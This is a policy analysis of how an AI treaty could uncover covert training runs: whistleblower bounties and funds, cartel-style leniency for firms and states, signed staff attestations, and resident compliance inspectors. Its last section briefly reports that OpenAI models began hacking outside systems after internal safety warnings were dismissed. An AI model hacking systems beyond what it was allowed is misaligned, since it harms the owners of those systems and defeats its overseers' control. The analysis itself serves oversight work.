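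A treaty could improve a whistleblower's odds of being paid by requiring payment as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation, under published rules that left officials little discretion. It could also guarantee to replace some of the whistleblower's lost income. If it guaranteed $10 million, the award needed in the original calculation would drop to $40 million. A researcher willing to give up $15 million to do the right thing would also need a smaller award, of $20 million.

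The SEC has awarded whistleblowers more than $80 million a few times, and its record is nearly $279 million, in 2023. But at the SEC's maximum rate of 30%, an $80 million award requires a fine of about $267 million. The computing for the engineer's six-week run cost only about $8 million, so a treaty that based its fines on that cost could not fund an award close to that size. Worldwide turnover is a better basis. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of theirs. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, which would fund a $90 million award at the 30% rate.

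Perhaps no amount of money would persuade someone who expects to go to prison for reporting, or whose parents might. Surveillance also makes a large award hard to use. An engineer in Shenzhen who suddenly had $80 million would be easy to identify, so the inspectorate would have to hold the money abroad until the engineer could leave, and the award would have to come with asylum.

### False reports, mixed motives and waiting

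Bounties could attract false reports as well as true ones. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that courts dismissed a larger share of suits in healthcare, where whistleblowers could earn rewards, than in other industries. The SEC's experience is less reassuring, because two people can submit nearly half of a year's tips. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But that rule covers award claims and doesn't stop anyone from sending tips.

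A bounty would make each report less reliable only if false reports grew faster than true ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, 60 true reports and 294 false ones gave each reported site a 17% chance of guilt. If a bounty doubled both, the chance would still be 17%, and inspectors would hear about 120 guilty sites instead of 60. They would also have 588 false reports to check, so the bounty's usefulness would depend on having enough staff. Beri and Baker accordingly treat staff to sift tips as a separate requirement from the rewards.

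Paying only for confirmed violations doesn't deter guessing. Someone could report every large data center in a country and hope that one was in violation. The SEC's requirement of independent knowledge helps, and an AI inspectorate could likewise refuse to pay for a report that contained only what an outsider could have guessed. It would also have to refuse to pay anyone who caused the violation. Otherwise a cluster administrator could start an oversized training job, report it and collect the reward.

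Payment might also drive out moral motives, which nearly all the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had. Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested this in *The Incentives Matrix*, a survey experiment with more than 2,000 people. They found that money mattered most when people didn't find the misconduct very serious. When people were morally outraged, a reward could be unnecessary or even put them off. Butler and colleagues, however, found that rewards did not substantially weaken the effect of wanting other people's approval.

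The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a bounty would affect staff differently depending on how serious they think the violation is. A researcher who thinks the covert project could kill everyone doesn't need a bounty, and may find the offer insulting. A contractor who sees the violation as a paperwork offence might report it only for money. The inspectorate could let people refuse the award or give it to charity, and could present part of it as compensation for lost income. Most governments would probably try to dismiss the whistleblower as a paid traitor, and these options would also make that harder.

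Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for fraud. If the award is a share of a fine that grows with the violation, an insider earns more by letting the violation continue. Suppose the fine is proportional to the computing used, and an engineer discovers a prohibited training run at the end of its third week. Waiting one more week would raise the award by a third. Even if only the first person to report gets paid, waiting raises the expected award as long as the chance that a colleague reports that week is below 25%. If five people on the team know about the run, that chance would usually be far lower.

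The SEC deals with this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, but it has to work out when the person knew enough to report. An AI treaty could instead offer a bonus when a report stops a run before it finishes, and base the award on the size of the planned run. The engineer would then gain nothing by waiting for the run to use more computing. The bonus should not require complete evidence, or people would stay silent while they collected it.

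The SEC may raise an award if the whistleblower first used the company's internal reporting system. In a treaty, this rule would be harmful because it would pay people who report a covert project more if they warned the violator first.

### Who would pay if the violator is a state?

Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers could receive 10–30% of the sanction, as SEC whistleblowers do. This works when a company has broken its own country's law, because the government can collect the fine. If the government itself ordered the run, it may deny the violation, leave the treaty or refuse to pay. The whistleblower would then receive nothing, like the person who won an SEC award in September 2025 but was paid nothing, and might also be living in exile. Insiders would expect this, so a bounty paid by the violator would be least effective at encouraging the reports that other states need most.

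| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on the violator | Costs other members nothing | A guilty state may not pay |
| Standing fund | Can pay as soon as inspectors confirm a violation | Members must agree on contributions in advance |
| Seized assets | Makes the violator pay against its will | Slow, and possible only where other states control the assets |
| Rewards from one government | Needs no agreement with the suspected state | Looks like espionage, and won't cover that government's own violations |

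A standing fund would solve most of the problem. Members would pay in when they joined, and an independent panel would release an award once inspectors had confirmed a violation, even if no one imposed a penalty. The fund would not have to be very large. The SEC's fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. A $500 million fund could pay six awards of $80 million and would cost about as much as 16,000 H100 chips did in 2025. It could also keep any fines that violators paid.

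The harder question is who controls the fund. If the treaty's Executive Council had to approve each payment by consensus, the United States or China could veto an award to its own citizen. Members should therefore give up control of the money when they contribute it. Some members will object to paying foreigners to inform on them, and the most detailed AI treaty leaves out compensation for this reason. But every member would face the same risk, and a state that intended to comply would expect the fund to pay mostly for exposing others.

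Seized assets would be a useful supplement. As a precedent, the UN Security Council ordered states in 1992 to hand over frozen proceeds from Iraqi oil, partly to pay for weapons inspections. The Council could do that because Iraq had lost a war and had no veto. It could not do the same to the United States or China, which do have vetoes, and international law generally protects a central bank's reserves from foreign courts. Chips are no easier to seize while they are on the violator's territory. Even if the engineer's company surrendered its 4,000 H100s, they would have been worth about $125 million at 2025 prices, and 30% of that is less than half of the $80 million award. The chips would also lose value every month the dispute continued.

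A single government can act faster than a treaty body. The US State Department has run Rewards for Justice since 1984, mainly to get information about terrorists, and has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. In 2003 it approved $30 million for an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons Uday and Qusay were hiding. The program has since expanded to foreign hackers and election interference, and in 2024 it offered up to $15 million for information about Chinese nationals accused of sending American electronics to Iran. The US government pays the rewards itself, so no money has to come from the target.

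That makes it the most practical option before a treaty exists, and a fallback if the inspectorate fails. As the main system, it has serious drawbacks. The secretary of state decides whether to pay, so an insider can't be sure of getting a reward. The US government would have little reason to reward someone for exposing an American project, so China would need its own program, and the two governments would be bidding for each other's researchers. A Chinese engineer who took American money would also find it very hard to claim they had acted for the treaty. The same payment would be easier to defend if it came from a fund China had contributed to.

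### Bounties for smuggled AI chips

The closest thing to an AI bounty under serious discussion concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions with shell companies and false paperwork. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Many people handle a smuggled server, including resellers, freight agents and warehouse staff, and few of them have much loyalty to the smuggler. Beri and Baker list chip smuggling as one of the areas where an AI whistleblower program could help.

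In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. It would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, a whistleblower program modelled on the SEC's. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and receive 10–30% of the fines collected. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. Some smuggling may already qualify for a reward under a 2022 law that lets the US Treasury pay 10–30% of penalties for money laundering and sanctions violations, but a breach of the chip rules isn't enough by itself.

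The bounties could be large. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the sale, so a shipment of 1,000 H100s worth about $31 million could bring a fine of $62 million and an award of $6 million to $19 million for a freight agent who reported it.

Such a program would also help to verify a treaty, since smuggled chips could supply a hidden data center. It would work best against American manufacturers and distributors that can pay large fines. A shell company in Hong Kong can close before anyone fines it, which would leave the whistleblower's 30% share worth nothing. Congress could avoid this by adding a fixed payment for each chip that a report helped to recover or trace. At $1,000 per chip, a whistleblower would receive $1 million for 1,000 H100s even if the government never collected a fine.

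## Could leniency for the first to confess break up covert cooperation?

People and companies that helped commit a violation often have the best evidence of it, but they won't come forward if confessing means punishment. Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. They usually address it by offering leniency to the first member to confess, who escapes punishment while the others are still punished. Of the 66 jurisdictions in data collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 61 now have a leniency program.

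Leniency could help with an AI treaty because a large training run often involves more than one company. One may train the model, another may own the data center and a third may supply the chips. If they hide a run together, each has to trust the others not to confess first.

### How the United States made confession attractive

The United States has offered leniency since 1978, but at first prosecutors had wide discretion over who received it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fighting Cartels*, few companies applied in those years, and the program uncovered no international cartels.

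*Status Report* (Hammond 2002) describes three changes the department made in August 1993. Leniency became automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. A company could still qualify after an investigation had started. And prosecutors would no longer charge any of its officers, directors or employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Some companies were too late because a partner had confessed less than one business day earlier.

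Confessing late could be expensive. In a cartel that fixed the price of graphite electrodes, the first company to confess paid no criminal fine, the second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million. Other factors, such as the size of each company's sales, probably explain some of the difference.

Since 2022, U.S. policy has also required a company to report promptly once it discovers the violation (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022). The company can report before it has a complete case by asking for a "marker", which holds its place in line while it investigates.

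### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are breaking the rules together. Each has gained 50 so far and expects to gain 100 in total if nobody stops them. The fine is 200. If both stay silent, the authorities still have a 20% chance of catching them.

If both stay silent, each expects 100 minus 20% of the 200 fine, or 60. A firm that confesses alone keeps the 50 it has already gained and pays no fine, but gives up the rest. Its silent partner gets 50 minus the fine, or −150. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects 50 minus half the fine, or −50.

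| What the firm does | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 60 | −150 |
| Confesses | 50 | −50 |

Mutual silence is an equilibrium, which means neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. But a little doubt about its partner is enough to make confession a firm's better choice. If a firm thinks its partner will confess with probability q, silence is worth 60 − 210q and confession is worth 50 − 100q. Confession is better once q exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. A firm with no idea what its partner will do might put the chance at one half. It would expect to lose 45 by staying silent and to break even by confessing.

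The firms need much more trust in each other when the authorities are good at catching violators:

| Chance of detection if both stay silent | Value of mutual silence | A firm should confess if it puts its partner's chance of confessing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 33% |
| 10% | 80 | 23% |
| 20% | 60 | 9% |
| 30% | 40 | Confession is always better |

At 30%, a firm should confess even if it is certain that its partner won't, because mutual silence is worth only 40. Confessing becomes the better choice above 25%. Inspections can therefore lead firms to confess even if inspectors catch few violators.

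The game also helps explain why the 1978 program failed. If prosecutors grant leniency only half the time, a firm that confesses alone expects −50 instead of 50. At 20% detection, it should then stay silent unless it thinks its partner is at least 69% likely to confess. Offering leniency to every firm that confesses would also fail, because two firms could both confess, keep 50 each, and still profit from breaking the rules.

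### Does it work on real cartels?

Leniency clearly brings in confessions, but it is harder to tell whether it prevents cartels, because nobody can count the hidden ones. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how the number of discoveries should change after a leniency reform. If the reform makes confession more likely, discoveries should jump as existing cartels break up. If it also discourages firms from starting new cartels, discoveries should then fall. Miller found this pattern around the 1993 reform in 222 American indictments from 1985 to 2005.

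The effect is less clear over a longer period. For *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) collected data on 524 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and had enough to analyse 247. The reform had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up. Fewer cartels seemed to form afterwards, but that could be chance. They suggest that prosecutors had moved from small local cartels to multinational ones, which may have hidden an effect.

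*Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison because the European Union introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain did so for its domestic cartels in 2008. The study used each as a check on the other, with 243 cases in total. At first, detected cartels had lasted about twice as long as those detected before leniency. In the long run, they had lasted roughly half as long. This is probably because the weakest cartels collapse when leniency arrives, so authorities initially catch the long-lived ones that remain, while cartels formed later don't survive as long. But the data can't show whether leniency makes undetected cartels more stable.

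*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) gives some reason to worry about leniency. In its laboratory experiment, participants played firms that could form cartels and report them. Without leniency, the risk of fines reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because participants used the fines to punish partners who cheated. Leniency deterred more cartels but made those that still formed more stable. Prices fell when participants could also earn a reward for reporting. In the two-firm game, adding a reward of more than 10 would make confessing the better choice even with a 20% chance of detection.

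Leniency can also become too generous. In *Cartels and Leniency*, a review of two decades of research, Spagnolo and Marvão warn that authorities can use it to win many convictions while weakening deterrence, because each deal reduces someone's punishment.

Recent data on leniency applications are hard to interpret. In the countries covered by the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), applications fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. According to the OECD (2025), they then rose to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, and fell by 20% the next year. The yearly changes imply that applications in 2024 were more than a third below their 2015 level. The yearly figures exclude the United States.

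The pandemic explains part of the fall, because authorities stopped most of their surprise searches in 2020 and firms had less to fear from staying silent. Leniency may also have deterred some cartels from forming. Authorities may also have come to rely on confessions and done less detective work of their own, making silence safer. That would match the game, in which a lower chance of detection makes firms more willing to trust each other.

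Lawsuits may also help explain the fall in leniency applications. Customers can still sue a company for damages after it receives leniency, and more countries now allow such suits. Competition Policy International (2022) reports that the fall accelerated in several places that had recently begun to allow them. But applications also fell steeply in the United States, which has allowed private suits for much longer, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a company that confessed could still be sued, because a large enough claim would cancel the benefit of leniency.

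### Companies that hide a training run together

Suppose the engineer's company had rented its 4,000 chips from a cloud provider that knew about the hidden run and helped to disguise it. The company might gain $1 billion from the new model, but at $2 per chip-hour the provider would earn only about $8 million in rent. If the provider faced a fine of $300 million (3% of a $10 billion turnover) and would lose the rent whether it confessed or was caught, it should confess if it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 3%. The company could raise that threshold to 25% by paying $100 million for silence, but the provider's finance staff might then ask what the money was for.

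Under a US policy called "Amnesty Plus", a company that is too late to win leniency for one cartel can reduce its fine by revealing another. Hammond reported that more than half of about 30 grand jury investigations into suspected international cartels had begun with evidence from an investigation of a different industry. Cloud providers have many customers, so a provider caught hiding one customer's training run could similarly earn a smaller penalty by revealing another customer's run.

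Leniency is less promising when the partners' interests are closely tied. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as have Amazon and Google in Anthropic. A provider that exposed a company it partly owned would damage its own investment. Google also designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models, so it could carry out a covert training run without any large partner that might confess.

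A price-fixing cartel earns money every month, whereas an AI model is worth little when half-trained and may be worth a great deal once finished. If a firm could finish the model, confess and keep it, leniency would remove the risk of violating the treaty. In the two-firm game, the firm would keep the full 100 by confessing and get 60 by staying silent. The treaty should therefore make every violator give up the model, including the one that confesses.

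However, that makes confession less attractive. If both firms lose everything they have gained whenever the violation is discovered, mutual silence is worth 40 and confessing alone is worth nothing. A firm should then confess only if it thinks its partner is more than about 29% likely to confess, up from 9%. A larger fine would lower that threshold. The treaty could also let a firm that confesses before the run finishes keep its licence to do permitted work, which would give it a reason to confess early.

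Speed is also a problem. The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's data lasted about six years on average, while the hidden run lasts six weeks. In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Zhou and Gartner studied 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that firms often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. A joint training run might be over before either partner had a reason to confess, so leniency would probably expose more finished runs than it stopped. It could still discourage companies from agreeing to a joint run, because each would know that the other could report it for years afterwards.

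The company, its provider and the chips could also be in three different countries. Leniency in one would be of little use if the other two could still prosecute. Europe has a version of this problem, since the EU's program binds only the European Commission, not the member states' authorities. An AI treaty could require every signatory to honour leniency granted by any other. The inspectorate could issue the markers, so that there was a single record of who came first.

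### Managers who took part

Even a company without partners has to rely on its staff to hide a violation. A manager who ordered false logs, or an administrator who wrote them, could prove the violation but may have committed a crime. A ban on retaliation would protect them for reporting the violation, but not necessarily from prosecution for their part in it.

US antitrust law has a separate *Leniency Policy for Individuals* for people who approach the authorities on their own instead of with their company. They have good reason to fear prosecution, because price-fixing carries up to ten years in prison. Glad, the official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, pointed out in the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that shareholders pay a company's fine, but managers have to serve their own prison sentences.

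Glad's speech concerned companies that use shared software to fix prices. He argued that engineers, data scientists and product managers could all report such a scheme, while only a few executives might know about a traditional cartel. In July 2025 the department also began to offer rewards for antitrust tips, and it paid the first one in January 2026, so a company now has to worry that its own employees, as well as its partners, will report first. *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that this may push companies to seek leniency sooner. But *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that no single employee may have the full picture, which is equally true of a hidden training run.

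Each manager has more reason to confess first as more managers take part. If a manager has five accomplices and each independently has a 2% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. With payoffs like those in the two-firm game, that would be enough to make confession the better choice. Managers who share the same loyalty or fear won't decide independently, though, so the real chance could be much lower.

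A treaty would also have to settle whether the person who ordered the run could receive leniency. That person probably has the best evidence, including evidence of the company's motive. But an executive who could order a violation, then confess once discovery looked likely and leave the staff to be punished, would have little to fear. A reasonable compromise would be to give people who followed orders full immunity and offer the person in charge only a shorter sentence.

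Leniency works only if there is a punishment to escape. Governments would need to make it a crime to take part in a hidden run, and people would have to believe that prosecutors would enforce the law.

### Why it fits a government's own project poorly

Leniency is much weaker when a single government runs the covert project. Cartel members are separate firms, and each can decide to leave. The people on a government project answer to the same leaders, who can watch them all, forbid them to resign and punish anyone who talks.

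The officials also face no threat from an outside court. A government that ordered a training run won't prosecute the staff who carried it out, and an international inspectorate can't arrest them. An official risks almost no penalty by staying silent but may go to prison for confessing, so silence is the better choice no matter how likely colleagues are to confess.

A firm that leaves a cartel can also keep selling its products, whereas an official who exposes a state project may have to flee the country. Immunity from a foreign prosecutor would be little help with that.

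Leniency could still persuade outside suppliers to a state project to confess. A government may need foreign companies to supply chips, cooling equipment or construction work, and courts it doesn't control can prosecute those companies. European authorities arrested several suppliers to A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network for illegal exports. Offering immunity to the first supplier who confessed might have exposed the network sooner, although it is impossible to know. Officials who expect their government to fall may also start to worry about prosecution by the next one.

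Two states that hide a project together are closer to a cartel. One might provide the researchers while the other hosts the chips, and the host could lose more from sanctions than it gained from the model. Each would then have some reason to confess first. But allies usually depend on each other for much more than one project, and a small host might fear its partner's anger more than the treaty's penalties.

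### Amnesty for a state that admits a violation

A government may want to end a violation but fear the consequences of admitting it. Its leaders may have just taken office, as Boris Yeltsin had when he acknowledged the Soviet germ-weapons program, or they may have discovered that a ministry broke the rules without their approval. An amnesty would let them disclose the violation without facing sanctions.

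Governments sometimes confess because they expect someone else to expose them, as Iraq did after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. A cartel member that stops trusting a partner confesses for the same reason. But the documents Iraq handed over were incomplete, so an amnesty should depend on a full account that inspectors can check. Inspectors would need access to the site, the logs and the staff, and the amnesty should lapse if they later found that the government had held something back.

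The worst risk is that a state would train a forbidden model, use it and then apply for amnesty. It should at least have to surrender the model and put the chips under monitoring. Even then, its researchers would remember the methods they had developed, and the state might already have used the model to design weapons or better AI. An amnesty for a finished model would therefore leave other states much worse off than an amnesty for a training run that the government stopped halfway.

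The safest time for an amnesty is when the treaty begins. At least hundreds of thousands of AI chips have no known owner, and some governments will not know everything their own companies and ministries have. States could have six months, for example, to correct their declarations without penalty. Later excuses would also be less believable, since a government that had missed the deadline would have to explain why.

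After that, the terms should get stricter over time, and a state should not get amnesty for a violation that inspectors have already asked about. The 1993 reform suggests the terms should also be automatic. If the draft treaty's Executive Council decided each case by consensus, a government would have to confess before it knew whether its main rival would forgive it. States might accept automatic amnesty for undeclared chips and unfinished runs, but they would probably insist on judging a completed model for themselves.

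## What would signed attestations and embedded compliance officers add?

Bounties, leniency and protected channels all depend on somebody deciding to come forward. A treaty could also require certain people to speak. It could require attestations, which are signed personal statements that an organisation complies, and penalise people who lie in them. It could also place compliance officers inside AI companies and require them to look for violations and report them.

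Suppose a cluster administrator at the engineer's company knows about the hidden training run but wants no trouble. Without an attestation, the administrator can keep quiet, which is often not a crime. If administrators must sign a statement every three months that their chips did no undeclared training, this one has to refuse or lie. If the administrator refuses, inspectors know where to look. Lying on the statement is an offence in itself, so prosecutors can charge the administrator without finding out who planned the run. Inspectors also get the name of someone to question, who can't claim that the subject never came up.

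The requirement could backfire, though, because an administrator who has signed a false statement has their own crime to hide and so has more reason to stay silent. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting people correct a statement within, say, 60 days without punishment.

### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

The usual model for signed attestations is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that should catch errors and fraud.

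Section 906, reproduced in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, adds a second certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who signs knowing that the report breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is also "willful", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

The act was less clear about refusals to sign. Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that section 906 seemed to set no criminal penalty for failing to submit a certificate. The Justice Department later said, in a letter in the Congressional Record (2003), that it could prosecute a willful failure under an older securities law. An AI treaty should settle in advance how refusals will be handled. Punishing an honest employee for refusing would defeat the purpose of requiring a signature, but a company that can't supply one should have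 to explain why and expect an inspection.

### Did the signatures improve financial reporting?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) provides only weak evidence that signed attestations improve financial reporting. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the act and reported surveys in which informed people saw benefits for financial reporting. But according to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review also concluded that it was hard to make the case that the act had been beneficial overall. The act introduced outside audits of internal controls and a new regulator for auditors at about the same time as the signatures, so even a clear improvement would not show that the signatures caused it.

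In practice, the SEC has also done little to punish false certificates. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) describes a study of more than two decades of enforcement, which found that the SEC had rarely pursued them and had mostly named executives of smaller companies. Zito's *SOX 302 Certifications*, a lawyer's review of the first five years, found that the SEC usually added the charge to a fraud case it could have brought anyway. In shareholders' lawsuits, appeals courts refused to treat a false certificate alone as a sign of fraud, because every accounting error would then look like fraud. They wanted evidence that the executive had ignored "red flags".

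The case of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits for years, is more encouraging. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, nearly resigned in August 2002 over having to sign the new certificate. He signed it, but went to prosecutors the following March. He and another executive pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. The company's founder, Richard Scrushy, faced the same charge, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, in The New York Sun, quoted a commentator who said that cases against chief executives were evidently not "slam-dunks". So the signature may have helped to end the fraud, though it didn't help to convict the man prosecutors considered its leader.

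Zito's example of failure is Tenet Healthcare, whose executives signed certificates while, according to the SEC, hiding how much of the company's growth came from a loophole in Medicare payments. Tenet paid $10 million without admitting the allegations. But the scheme began before the act, so the certificates could at most have cut it short. Some executives may not take the certificate seriously. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint against a chief executive who allegedly signed a filing and its certificate without reading either.

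The main benefit of signed attestations may come before anyone signs, because executives who are personally liable want to know what they are signing. FM magazine's *Lawmakers reflect on Sarbanes-Oxley's effect on corporate culture* reports that Senator Paul Sarbanes recalled meeting an internal auditor who could never get in to see the chief executive before the law passed but could walk straight into the office afterwards. This is one anecdote from someone with an interest in the law's success. Even Cunningham (2025), who told a House subcommittee that the act had become a costly exercise in process, wanted regulators to give officers' certificates more weight than standard audit language.

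A certificate can also make outsiders too trusting. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore theorise that companies subject to the act may be partly shielded from the consequences of breaking it, because the stricter rules make them look more legitimate. An AI inspectorate should therefore not treat staff signatures as a reason to inspect a company less often.

### Five signatures from different divisions

Scher cites Sarbanes-Oxley as a model but would have ordinary employees sign as well as executives. Companies at high risk of doing forbidden research would periodically submit statements that no such research is active or planned. These would come from several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions. Scher considers this cheap and straightforward but expects it to be "ineffective against a highly competent adversary".

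One reason is that a competent violator would choose signatories who don't know about the violation. Suppose the engineer's company has 200 employees, including 20 cluster administrators, and the only people who know about the hidden run are five of those administrators.

| Who signs | Chance that at least one signatory knows about the run |
|---|---|
| Five people the company picks | 0%, if it picks carefully |
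| Five people inspectors draw at random from all 200 | 12% |
| Five people inspectors draw at random from the 20 administrators | 81% |
| All 20 administrators | 100% |

The scheme is therefore much stronger if inspectors choose the signatories and concentrate on the jobs that would reveal a violation. These figures only give the chance that someone has to choose between refusing and lying, and a company could still fill those jobs with loyal staff or threaten the people already in them. Staff should also sign in private, during their regular visits to the inspectorate's building, so that managers can't see who refused.

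The wording also matters, because five employees of a large company can't honestly swear that nobody in it is planning forbidden research. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this by requiring officers to certify only what they know, but that gives them a reason to avoid finding out. A better statement for an administrator would cover their own work, such as "I have read the list of declared jobs on my cluster and know of no others." The chief executive could sign the broader statement and take responsibility for the procedures behind it.

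Quarterly statements would often come too late. If a six-week training run starts at a random point in a 13-week quarter, there is only a 46% chance that a signing date falls during the run. Otherwise, nobody has to lie until the company already has the model. With monthly statements, a signing date would always fall during a run of that length.

These measures would do little to prevent violations in a government's own project. Domestic courts would have to punish false attestations, and a government that ordered a prohibited training run could also order its staff to sign. A minister's signature would still make later exposure more embarrassing and make it harder to blame the violation on a rogue department.

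### Three kinds of embedded officer

Someone who signs an attestation reports on work they happen to know about, while a compliance officer has a duty to investigate. How much an officer finds depends heavily on who employs them.

| Officer | Who pays | What they may see | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance officer at a US bank | The bank | Accounts and transactions, through systems that the bank funds | The bank's managers and board; the US Treasury about suspicious transactions |
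| Court-appointed monitor | Usually the company | Whatever the court's order covers | The court, and often the prosecutors |
| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | The nuclear regulator, the NRC, which recovers most of its costs from industry fees | Almost anything a regular plant employee can see, without notice | The NRC |

American banks must appoint someone to run their checks for money laundering. They generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction, and they may not warn the customer. An AI treaty could copy the rule against warnings, so that an officer who found a hidden training run would have to tell the inspectorate without telling the company first. But a bank's officer mostly reports on customers, while this officer would be reporting on the employer they depend on for salary, access and promotion.

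Monitors are more independent, but they normally arrive only after a company has broken the law. The company may also resist. When a judge appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple in 2013, after an e-book price-fixing case, Apple objected to his fees and to requests to interview its executives. Under an AI treaty, a monitor would suit a company that inspectors had already caught breaking the rules.

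Scher's proposal resembles the third kind. The inspectorate would place full-time auditors inside selected high-risk companies, as the NRC has done at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Scher notes that companies would probably find it easier to keep records and hand them over on request, but that this would give weaker evidence. He puts more faith in watching declared companies with automated tools that review code and monitor what AI models are doing. An on-site auditor could check that the company had not switched those tools off.

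In the engineer's case, a resident inspector who could read the job scheduler and the power meters might have noticed within days that one job had taken over 4,000 chips. Placing two inspectors at each of 100 declared data centers would require 200 inspectors. Assuming each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $60 million a year.

### Capture and exclusion

Officers who work among the same people every day may come to share their point of view or hope for a job with them, which regulators call capture. The clearest evidence on how to prevent it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned some auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund, and independent staff rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely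 to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result, but an AI inspectorate could adopt all of the changes.

Government inspectors can lose their independence too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten about six inches into the lid of the reactor vessel, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors there. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner. The NRC moves its resident inspectors between plants every few years to keep them independent, and an AI inspectorate would need to do the same.

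Exclusion is harder to prevent than capture. The operator of a nuclear plant can't hide the reactor from an inspector who works there, but a company can run a secret job on chips that the inspector walks past every day. It could give the inspector an edited copy of the scheduler's records, or say that a customer's contract forbids access to part of the building. A government could classify the project and refuse the inspector a security clearance. The treaty could make any refusal of access a violation, so that an inspector could report a locked room without knowing what was in it. But the inspectorate can't place inspectors at sites it doesn't know about, so finding undeclared data centers would still depend on whistleblowers and intelligence services.

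### What AI companies accepted in 2026

American AI companies have agreed to have compliance staff, but these staff won't answer to anyone outside the company. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to the deadlines in the table.

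| Layer | What the company agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date to finish |
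| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

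These auditors most resemble the bank's compliance officer because their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Basu also describes the weakness of internal warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. The government has shown some interest in hearing about such problems itself. In October its AI task force told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

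The auditors also won't be checking for treaty violations. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they will assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". Those controls concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that misbehave, so a well-behaved model from a training run 14 times over a treaty's limit could pass.

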